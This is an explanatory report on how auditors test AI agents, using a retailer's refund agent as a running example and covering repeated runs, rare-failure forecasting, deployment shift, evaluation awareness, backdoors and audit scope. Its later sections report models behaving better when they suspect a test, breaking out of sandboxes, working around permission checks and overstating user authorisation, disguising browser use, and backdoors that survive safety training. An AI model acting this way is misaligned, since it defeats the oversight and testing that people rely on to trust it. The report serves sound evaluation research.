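Testers can also mislead themselves by choosing when to stop. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.6% has about a 5% chance of getting through a batch of 500 tests without a failure. A tester who runs up to ten batches and stops at the first clean one has about a 40% chance of getting one to report.

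*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that deals with both problems. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the tester checks it and whenever the tester stops. The method tracks an imaginary gambler who bets that this chance is below some threshold. The gambler wins a little after each session without a new kind of failure and loses much more after each session with one. For 95% confidence, testing can stop once the gambler has 20 times the original stake, because that would rarely happen if the chance were still above the threshold.

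The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a judge model had identified 538 kinds of failure. The limit held throughout in 97.3% of simulated test runs. The chance of meeting a new kind of failure started at about 15% and was still only slightly below 10% after 3,000 sessions. Showing that it was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Coding sessions are longer and more varied than refund requests, so tests of a refund agent may stop turning up new kinds of failure sooner.

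The guarantee also depends on a judgement about which failures are of the same kind. If the retailer treats every false claim to be the store manager as one known kind, but its repair stops only some phrasings, the calculated limit will be too low. The guarantee further assumes that the repair broke nothing else.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If the agent handles a request correctly once, the reasoning behind the rule of three implies only that its success rate on that request is probably above 5%. Five successes in five attempts raise the lower limit to 55%, and 20 in 20 raise it to 86%. Repeated testing matters because language models vary from one run to the next, and a retailer will face the same kind of request thousands of times.

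A Microsoft-led team measured the effect on tasks much like the retailer's. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support, such as refunding part of an order or changing a booking. A simulated customer talks to the agent, which has to ask for missing details, follow a written policy and use software tools. Automatic checks then inspect the final state of the databases, so an agent fails if it claims to have issued a refund but hasn't. Each model tried each task 20 times.

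| Model | Success on a single run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been only about 0.03%, so its failures are concentrated in the remaining tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 perform almost identically on a single run, but Astra mostly fails on the same tasks each time, while Kimi-K3's failures are more scattered. A retailer could identify the tasks Astra tends to fail and send them to an employee, but Kimi-K3's failures are harder to plan around.

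Li, Ko and colleagues deliberately wrote demanding tasks, so these percentages are not a good estimate of a typical refund agent's failure rate. The simulated customers were also cooperative, which real ones may not be. But the gap between the two columns is a good reason to distrust an audit that ran each scenario once.

An attacker needs the agent to give in only once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the standard name pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. If a refund agent refuses a fraudulent request 95% of the time, a fraudster who can start 20 fresh conversations has a 64% chance of getting the money. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once in 20 runs, but when an attacker makes the repeated attempts, they work against the retailer.

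Repeated sampling also changes safety results. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random variation, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

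Agents may be getting better at tasks faster than they are becoming dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks that include refunds and cancellations. The models attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed data formats.

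One study measured consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so it measures dependability separately from skill. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and hardly any on general ones. Many models still did worse when the researchers only rephrased a request, although they handled broken tools well. Newer models were better at judging how likely they were to be right.

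This is decent evidence of a lag, though it rests on few tasks. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the customer-service benchmark's original 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys, which can cause an agent's correct answers to be scored as failures. The team also ran the agents in only one software setup per benchmark and used a language model to judge safety violations.

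*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that financial firms repeat test runs, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. It also advises setting the minimum acceptable results before testing and reporting each measure separately, because a combined score can hide a weak result.

### Failures too rare to see in testing

Since 3 million clean tests are impractical for most audits, researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from small samples. An ordinary test records only whether the agent failed, but researchers can also measure how close it came to failing. Two messages may both fail to get a refund from the agent on the first try, even though one would succeed once in 100 attempts and the other once in 10 million.

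In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, forecast how risky the riskiest query will be in a much larger sample than the one tested. They estimate the probability, p, that the model responds to each test query in the unwanted way, then look at how p for the riskiest queries grows with the size of the sample. They track this using −ln p, a number that shrinks as p rises. They found that whenever the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by roughly the same factor each time.

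For example, suppose the auditor tries 1,000 messages on the refund agent, running each one many times. The tenth riskiest message gets a wrong refund 0.1% of the time and the riskiest 1% of the time. Between the one-in-100 message and the one-in-1,000 message, −ln p therefore falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the pattern continues, it falls to 3.1 for the riskiest message in 10,000, which means a 5% chance of a wrong refund, and to 1.4 for the riskiest in a million, which means a 26% chance. A single pass through the 1,000 test messages would most likely have produced no wrong refunds, but the failures would become expensive if a customer found that one-in-a-million message and posted it online.

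Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest risk scores, on a scale where the pattern is linear. They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

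A forecast counts as close if it is within a factor of ten of the true chance, which is a wide margin. If the true chance is 1%, a close forecast could be anything from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the experiments also measured only the probability of one harmful sentence, which is easy to compute, leaving out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in sampled answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

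The forecast assumes that the risk scores keep following the straight line far beyond the tested range, and that the test queries include the kinds that turn out to be riskiest in use. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test queries and real ones, and their largest forecasts covered samples about 1,000 times the size of the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how the second assumption can fail. If one customer in 50,000 writes in a dialect that confuses the refund agent, a sample of 1,000 messages will probably contain none of theirs, and the line will describe only the other customers. They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error,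 it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its worst scores fall on the line used for forecasting. This cut the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60 in two small artificial tasks. A developer might do this one day, but an auditor has to assess the agent as it is.

Measuring how close an agent came to failing also takes many runs. Repeating 1,000 refund conversations 100 times each means 100,000 runs, with the order database reset before every one. For single answers, Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by deliberately making a copy of the model less safe. They sample answers from the copy, where harmful ones are common, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were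 enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. The technique requires access to the model's internal workings, which an outside auditor will rarely have when the agent is built on another company's model. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

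### How often and how bad

Expected loss is how often harm occurs multiplied by its average cost. Most of the methods above estimate how often harm occurs. A performance evaluation can also give the average cost of the failures it observes. If an agent issues six wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations, averaging $60 each, the expected loss over 600,000 conversations a year is about $216,000. This figure is useful to an insurer, but turning it into a premium takes more steps.

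The failures that a sample misses may cost far more. Suppose the agent exposes the whole customer database in one conversation in 10 million, at a cost of $50 million each time. The retailer has 600,000 conversations a year, so the expected loss is $3 million a year, about 14 times the cost of the wrong refunds. A run of three million tests would have roughly a three-in-four chance of missing this failure. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method, including theirs, can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

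Rabanser and colleagues score the frequency of rule violations separately from their severity, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. In their customer-service tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare among the newest models, but 26 tasks were too few to estimate how rare.

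Red teaming can establish a minimum for how severe a failure could be, but not a maximum. If testers get the agent to reveal 40 customers' addresses, a more skilled or patient team might have obtained the whole database. The leak also doesn't show how often others will follow. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability.

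A red team that finds nothing provides some reassurance, but treating each message as a separate trial overstates it. Kaur counts 100 messages from one expert, each adjusted in light of the last reply, as one trial. A second trial requires a different expert to start again. The reassurance also depends on how much more often the team succeeds against flawed agents than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team succeeds against 90% of seriously flawed agents and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure cuts the odds that an agent is seriously flawed by a factor of nine. If the team still succeeded against 90% of seriously flawed agents but also against 85% of acceptable ones, its failure would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Auditors could measure a team's success rate against flawed agents by having it attack an agent with a known flaw. Kaur reports that AI laboratories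 often build such reference models but almost never publish the result.

Industries with catastrophic risks do not expect to establish safety by sampling alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion flight hours without such an error. Trout, whose company sells insurance for agents, and colleagues argue that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe because agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability. If so, a red team's findings from last year may understate the harm the same kind of agent could do now.

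Only the retailer's system design can cap losses, as the $200 refund limit does. A database permission that lets the agent open only the current customer's record would similarly limit a leak. An auditor can verify both limits in an afternoon, but learning as much about an agent without them would take millions of test conversations.

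## Why might an agent behave differently in use than in the audit?

An audit's failure rate is an average over the conversations the auditor chose, and real customers may make a different mix of requests. Suppose the retailer keeps its agent exactly as the auditor tested it. The agent pays wrong refunds on 0.1% of routine requests, such as returning an unworn shirt within a week, and on 5% of unusual ones, such as returning a gift that someone bought with a voucher. If 10% of the requests in the audit are unusual, the auditor finds a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. If 40% of real requests are unusual, the rate in use is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%. With 50,000 conversations a month, the retailer would expect 295 wrong refunds based on the audit but would pay about 1,030, even though the agent handles each kind of request as well as it did in the audit.

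### Correcting for the mix of requests

If the retailer knows the real mix of requests, the auditor can correct the estimate by reweighting. For example, an audit of 10,000 conversations might find nine failures in 9,000 routine requests and 50 in 1,000 unusual ones. If unusual requests are four times as common in use as in the audit, each of those 50 failures counts as four. Routine requests are then two-thirds as common, so the other nine failures count as six. The corrected estimate is 206 failures per 10,000 conversations, or 2.06%.

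The corrected figure depends mostly on the unusual requests, and a small audit may contain few of them. An audit of 1,000 conversations with the same mix would include only 100 unusual requests. Five failures among those would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.6%. An auditor who plans to reweight should test many unusual requests, even if customers rarely make them.

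The mix of requests is harder to learn before launch. If the agent replaces human staff, their chat logs are a good start, though customers may ask a machine for things they would not ask a person. The requests within each category also have to be similar in the audit and in use. If the audit's unusual requests were all about vouchers and the real ones are mostly about lost parcels, the 5% doesn't apply. Reweighting can't help with kinds of request that the audit left out.

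The mix of requests can also change after launch, for instance when customers return gifts in January. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across several model releases (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). The rate of a typical kind varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also edited its system prompts in those periods, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), the largest shift in the quality scores of an agent that conducts interviews, 0.34 standard deviations, came seven weeks after the last update to the live product. A change in who was being interviewed would explain it, but so would a delayed effect of the update or an unrecorded change.

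Brundage and colleagues warn that shifts in user behaviour can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that audit findings include the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when those conditions are no longer met. The retailer's report could limit its estimate to periods when unusual requests make up less than 15% of the total, which the retailer can check every week.

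### Long conversations, adaptive customers and other agents

Short conversations are quick to test, but some customers argue for an hour. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of wrongly agreeing to a refund in each reply, it fails in 0.5% of five-reply conversations and 5.8% of 60-reply ones. The 60-reply rate would be higher if the agent became more likely to agree as the customer persisted.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists very long exchanges among the blind spots of its automated audit, in which an AI investigator probes the model in about 4,100 simulated sessions. Users may need many turns to persuade a model to take a bad action. Long conversations can also exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, and the software then replaces older parts with a summary. In the retailer's case, a summary might keep the customer's complaint but omit that the order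 is 41 days old. Anthropic simulates this step but describes its coverage of long sessions as limited.

Short tests are not enough to establish how a model behaves in long ones. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in tests with several turns. An auditor can report failure rates by conversation length. The retailer can also hand every conversation to an employee after 20 replies, so that the agent never has a longer conversation than those tested.

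Customers also learn how to get refunds they aren't owed. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 conversations a month. At launch, one in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, and the agent gives in to 2% of them, so the retailer pays one fraudulent refund a month. If a phrase that works 60% of the time then circulates online and fraudsters become one customer in 100, the retailer pays 300 fraudulent refunds a month. Reweighting the audit for the larger number of fraudsters would predict only ten, because it would still assume that the agent gives in to 2% of them.

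The audit's hostile messages stay fixed while real attackers improve theirs, and the weakness attackers look for may be general. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is readier than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authority it cannot verify, and a customer posing as the store manager would exploit this weakness. AIUC-1's outside tests can be three months apart, which is long enough for a successful phrase to spread among attackers. Between tests, the retailer has to depend on limits in the payment software and on someone noticing a jump in refunds.

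Some of the retailer's customers may use their own AI agents to negotiate. Such an agent can open hundreds of conversations and may word its requests in ways no human tester would think of. The retailer might also use a second agent to approve refunds. In Anthropic's audit, the investigator plays the part of any other agents, and Anthropic concedes that this may not reproduce how real groups of agents interact.

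A second agent may also be a lenient reviewer. Anthropic had its models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes telling them that another copy of Claude had produced the transcript. Mythos 5.1 scored transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 higher when told they were Claude's. An effect that small would hardly change the number of wrong refunds, but testing the refund agent alone would not have found it.

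### Can a model recognise a test?

Reweighting and longer test conversations both rely on the agent treating a test customer as it would a real one. A model that can tell it is being tested may not do so. Researchers have several ways of measuring this ability, called evaluation awareness.

The most direct way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a finished conversation and ask whether it came from one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

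These scores depend on the researchers' choices, since questions that brought out awareness in one model could work poorly on another. The models also judged conversations partly by which AI had written the replies, and found Claude's replies more like real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that fails to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted.

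Developers often count how many times a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, traces the rise of such remarks in Anthropic's models. The count misses any model that recognises a test without mentioning it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite UK AI Security Institute results on two successive Claude models. The newer model mentioned tests far less often but identified them far more often when the institute asked afterwards.

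Anthropic has also begun using a tool that translates its models' internal activity into words. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 gave an emotionally dependent user good support over many simulated months. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but at several points the tool's output described it as a graded exercise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compiles the scores that Anthropic has published from this kind of analysis.

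| Model | What the researchers counted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tests for scheming in which the model reasoned about being evaluated | Up to a third | Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Audits in which it voiced awareness | 10–15%, against 1–3% for earlier models | *where we are on evaluation awareness* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tests mentioned unprompted; tests identified when asked | 11.0%; 12.5% | Donnelly and colleagues |
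| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same two measures | 2.3%; 45.5% | Donnelly and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Test conversations identified when asked | 98.9–100% | Williams and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Audits in which internal readings tied awareness to a choice the model made | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same measure | 43% | cheema |

The methods differ, so a reader can compare Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, or Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2, but not the top of the table with the bottom. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score partly reflects how obvious the tests were. Its reasoning relied on cues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It also mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A simulated customer asking about a refund would give fewer such clues than an exam question,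 so these rates may overstate how often the retailer's agent would recognise its audit.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem for an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can check this by suppressing the awareness and seeing what changes. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by steering, which means strengthening or weakening particular patterns in a model's internal activity as it runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when patterns linked to suspicion of fakery were weakened, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave when a test scenario tempted it to. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, presents this as what one would expect if awareness had been causing some of the good behaviour. The result could also arise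 because weakening a model's suspicion makes it less careful in general.

The effect varies between models. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* used steering on several openly available reasoning models and found that test awareness significantly affected their safety behaviour, but differently in each. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests.

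A model's behaviour also depends on what it infers the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it suspected a test of its limits. Similarly, a refund agent might pay too many refunds if it infers that the auditor is grading helpfulness, and too few if it suspects a fraud test.

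In November 2026, peralice tested the effect without steering in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. peralice gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 53%, down from 57%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task, but the result suggests that evidence from older models may not apply to newer ones.

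Some recent improvements in test scores are hard to interpret because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The drop could come partly from better behaviour and partly from better detection of tests. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 does little to estimate the direction or size of the effect that suspecting a test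 has on behaviour.

Suppose the refund agent pays wrong refunds in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 0.5% of the others. If it recognised tests as often as GPT-5.2 did, its failure rate would be about 0.10% in the audit and 0.48% in use. Reweighting the test conversations would help little, because the agent would classify only about 11 of every 1,000 as real. The true gap would probably be smaller, since asking a model whether it is being tested prompts it to look for signs of a test.

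Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 internally treated a situation as fake and took an unauthorised action. An agent may be careless with money it thinks isn't real, and the audit would then overstate the risk.

A model is more dangerous when it mistakes a real system for a test. In 2026, agents undergoing hacking tests attacked live websites, which showed that an agent in a test can do real damage whatever it believes about its surroundings. Anthropic's September report on Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's audit now also scores whether a model takes severely harmful actions after concluding that its situation is not real. Mythos 5.1 took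 such actions much less often than Mythos 5.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Making tests resemble use

Test writers can start by removing clues that the agent is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' suspicion depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. For the refund agent, that suggests giving the customer a plausible reason for the request before adding realistic order numbers. The paper also found that deleting instructions that ask a model to reflect on its own thinking removed its awareness of being tested, even in capable models.

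A tester with access to a model's internals can instead try to steer the model into acting as if it were in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The retailer's auditor will seldom have that access.

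A more practical approach is to replay real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model counts the bad replies, and their share is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. Since the users' messages are real, the new model has few clues that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests about as often as it did live traffic.

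Agents are harder to replay because they act through tools, and the systems behind the tools will have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge saw a real and a simulated ending to each session and tried to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A refund agent should be easier to replay, because the retailer can restore a copy of its order database from the day of each conversation.

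### Forecasts checked against real use

Replaying conversations produces a forecast that anyone with access to later traffic can check. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for three releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using traffic from August 2025 to March 2026. For the newest, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had changed the method after the model was released.

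Over 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests reuse prompts that caused trouble before. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

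A forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model was nearly as accurate on average as replay, partly because many of the 20 kinds were about as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. Replay did better on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It is therefore most useful when rates are about to change, or when there is no earlier rate to copy, as with a retailer's first agent.

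The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Differences between the test software and the live product caused most of the large errors. Without them, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked contributed less than the software differences. That may not hold for a product whose new abilities attract new kinds of request.

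Even a fivefold error matters to someone paying for the failures. With an error that large, a forecast of 300 wrong refunds a month could mean anything from 60 to 1,500. The forecasts may also be less accurate than they appear, because the same OpenAI grading model scored both the forecasts and the outcomes. If the grader misses some kind of misbehaviour both before and after release, the two figures would still match.

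Outside auditors usually lack a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With these older chats, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and in 64% of comparisons between two models the method correctly predicted which would misbehave more. The retailer's auditor has one advantage, because the retailer can share its own customer conversations.

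Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 allows a rougher comparison between audit and use. In the audit, the model was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to get around steps meant for human approval. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found rare cases of the same kind of problem, in which the model worked around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with others in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. The audit could not have predicted that frequency, because its results are scores from 1 to 10, which Anthropic says are mainly useful for comparing models.

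### Conditions the auditor never samples

An agent may fail only under a particular condition. The failure could be accidental, such as an error in how the agent counts 30 days for orders placed on 29 February. Someone could also have deliberately trained the model to misbehave only in response to a certain phrase or after a certain date. Researchers call the deliberate kind a backdoor and the condition its trigger.

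Suppose the condition arises in one real conversation in 2,000, and the agent then always pays a wrong refund. The retailer would pay 25 of these a month. An auditor who replayed 5,000 randomly chosen real conversations would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund. An auditor whose invented conversations never include the condition would not see any, however many tests they ran. The rule of three would still give its usual upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would apply only to conversations like the invented ones. If the condition is a date after the audit, real conversations from before the audit cannot contain it either.

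Looking inside the model is not yet a dependable substitute. Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add a "§" sign to their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it to leave both the sign and any mention of testing out of its reasoning. When its instructions named it as a member of that family, the model added the sign to 99.7% of answers on a general-knowledge exam and to 14.8% of answers in real chats. The researchers tried three types of existing tools, and none could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared.

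They describe this as an easy case in several respects. The model relied on conspicuous cues, and they knew which internal state they were looking for, whereas an auditor searching for a trigger would not know what the condition was or whether there was one. Safety training may not remove such behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour deliberately trained into a model persisted through safety training.

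The limits in the payment software would still cap the retailer's losses, and a daily comparison of refunds with the written policy would expose the leap-day error soon after the first affected customers wrote in.

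## Which uses of a system does an audit cover?

The auditor tested the retailer's agent on refund requests from website customers. If staff in the retailer's shops use the same agent to settle complaints at the counter, the reported failure rate gives them little guidance, even though the model, prompt and payment tool are identical. Anyone relying on an audit has to compare the uses it covered with their intended use.

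### The operating envelope

An agent's operating envelope is the conditions under which an organisation has approved it to work. In its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC defines the envelope as the authorised goals, tasks, users, data, tools, systems, environments, counterparties, actions and limits, plus the rules for approval, monitoring and escalation. It separately lists what may belong to the system itself, such as the model version, prompts, memory, credentials and any other agents involved. An auditor needs both lists, because the retailer could keep every component the same and still take the agent outside its envelope by opening the chat to business customers, whose orders run to thousands of dollars.

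The University of York's *1.1.1 Defining system scope*, guidance on robotic and autonomous systems, warns that assurance work ignores anything outside the system's definition and leaves it to someone else. Where several systems interact, the assessor has to decide whether to treat them separately or as a whole. Suppose the retailer uses a second agent to approve refunds. Both agents could pass separate audits that miss a failure occurring only when the approving agent reads the first agent's summary of an order instead of the order itself.

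A precise scope statement for the retailer's agent could look like this.

| Item | Covered by the audit | Example of a use outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with fixed settings | A cheaper model that takes over at busy times |
| Prompts and policies | The prompt and 30-day refund policy in force during testing | A 60-day policy for Christmas gifts |
| Data | The current customer's orders | Notes that warehouse staff attach to parcels |
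| Tools | Order lookup and refunds | Gift cards |
| Permissions | Refunds to the original payment card | Refunds to a bank account the customer names |
| Users | Private customers writing in English on the website | Business customers, or customers' own AI agents |
| Approval points | An employee approves refunds above $100 | Automatic approval when no employee is on duty |
| Limits | $200 a refund, 50 refunds a day | Higher limits during a sale |

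Public descriptions of certificates are much vaguer. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample scope statement for an invented company. It names the company's platform, its headquarters in Pleasanton, California, and the version and date of the document that lists the applicable controls, but no model, tool or permission. That level of detail is reasonable for a certificate about how a company manages AI, but far too vague for an audit of an agent.

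Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to accounting and advisory firms, announced that its "Field Agents" had achieved AIUC-1 certification. The announcement doesn't give the number of agents, their model versions or their data connections, and refers readers to an online trust centre. In it, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani says that auditors can now confidently certify agents as "safe to deploy for enterprises, at scale". Eleven weeks later, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety. The later statement more accurately describes what an auditor can certify.

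### From the model to one customer's agent

AIUC also told the Board that an assessment of the foundation model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". The retailer's prompt, tools and permissions can make a model's weakness worse or render it harmless. Suppose a developer finds that its model accepts a false claim of authority in 5% of test conversations. If the retailer's prompt tells the model to put keeping customers happy above everything else, the agent may accept such claims more often. If the payment software refunds only the original card, and only for orders it can find, a customer posing as the store manager gains much less. The auditor can use the 5% result to decide what to test in the agent, but a clean result for the model would not be a reason to skip the test.

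Model tests are still worth sharing because so many agents use the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a weakness found in one of their models could affect thousands of companies. But a model test can't distinguish a well-built refund agent from a badly built one that uses the same model.

Suppose the retailer buys its agent from a vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate, and the testers used a demonstration shop with a 30-day refund policy. The retailer then loads its own policy, connects its own order database and sets its own limits. AIUC recommends that banks use a provider's certificates when vetting the provider, but check separately that their own use of the product is properly configured and controlled. AIUC could profit from those extra checks, but the advice also limits what a buyer can conclude from the certificates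 AIUC issues to vendors, so commercial interest alone does not explain the advice.

How much of a vendor's audit applies to a customer's own use of the system depends on the type of evidence. If every customer runs the same code for enforcing refund limits, an auditor's review of that code is useful to all of them, and the retailer only has to check its own settings. A failure rate measured for one company applies much less well to another, because it depends on the wording of each company's refund policy and on who its customers are. To estimate its own rate, the retailer has to run its own test conversations, and 300 without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

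The retailer also needs to know which safeguards the vendor provides and which it must set up itself. In AIUC-1, a document dividing these responsibilities is part of an optional requirement (E017), so a certified vendor may not have one.

### Who decides what counts as the agent

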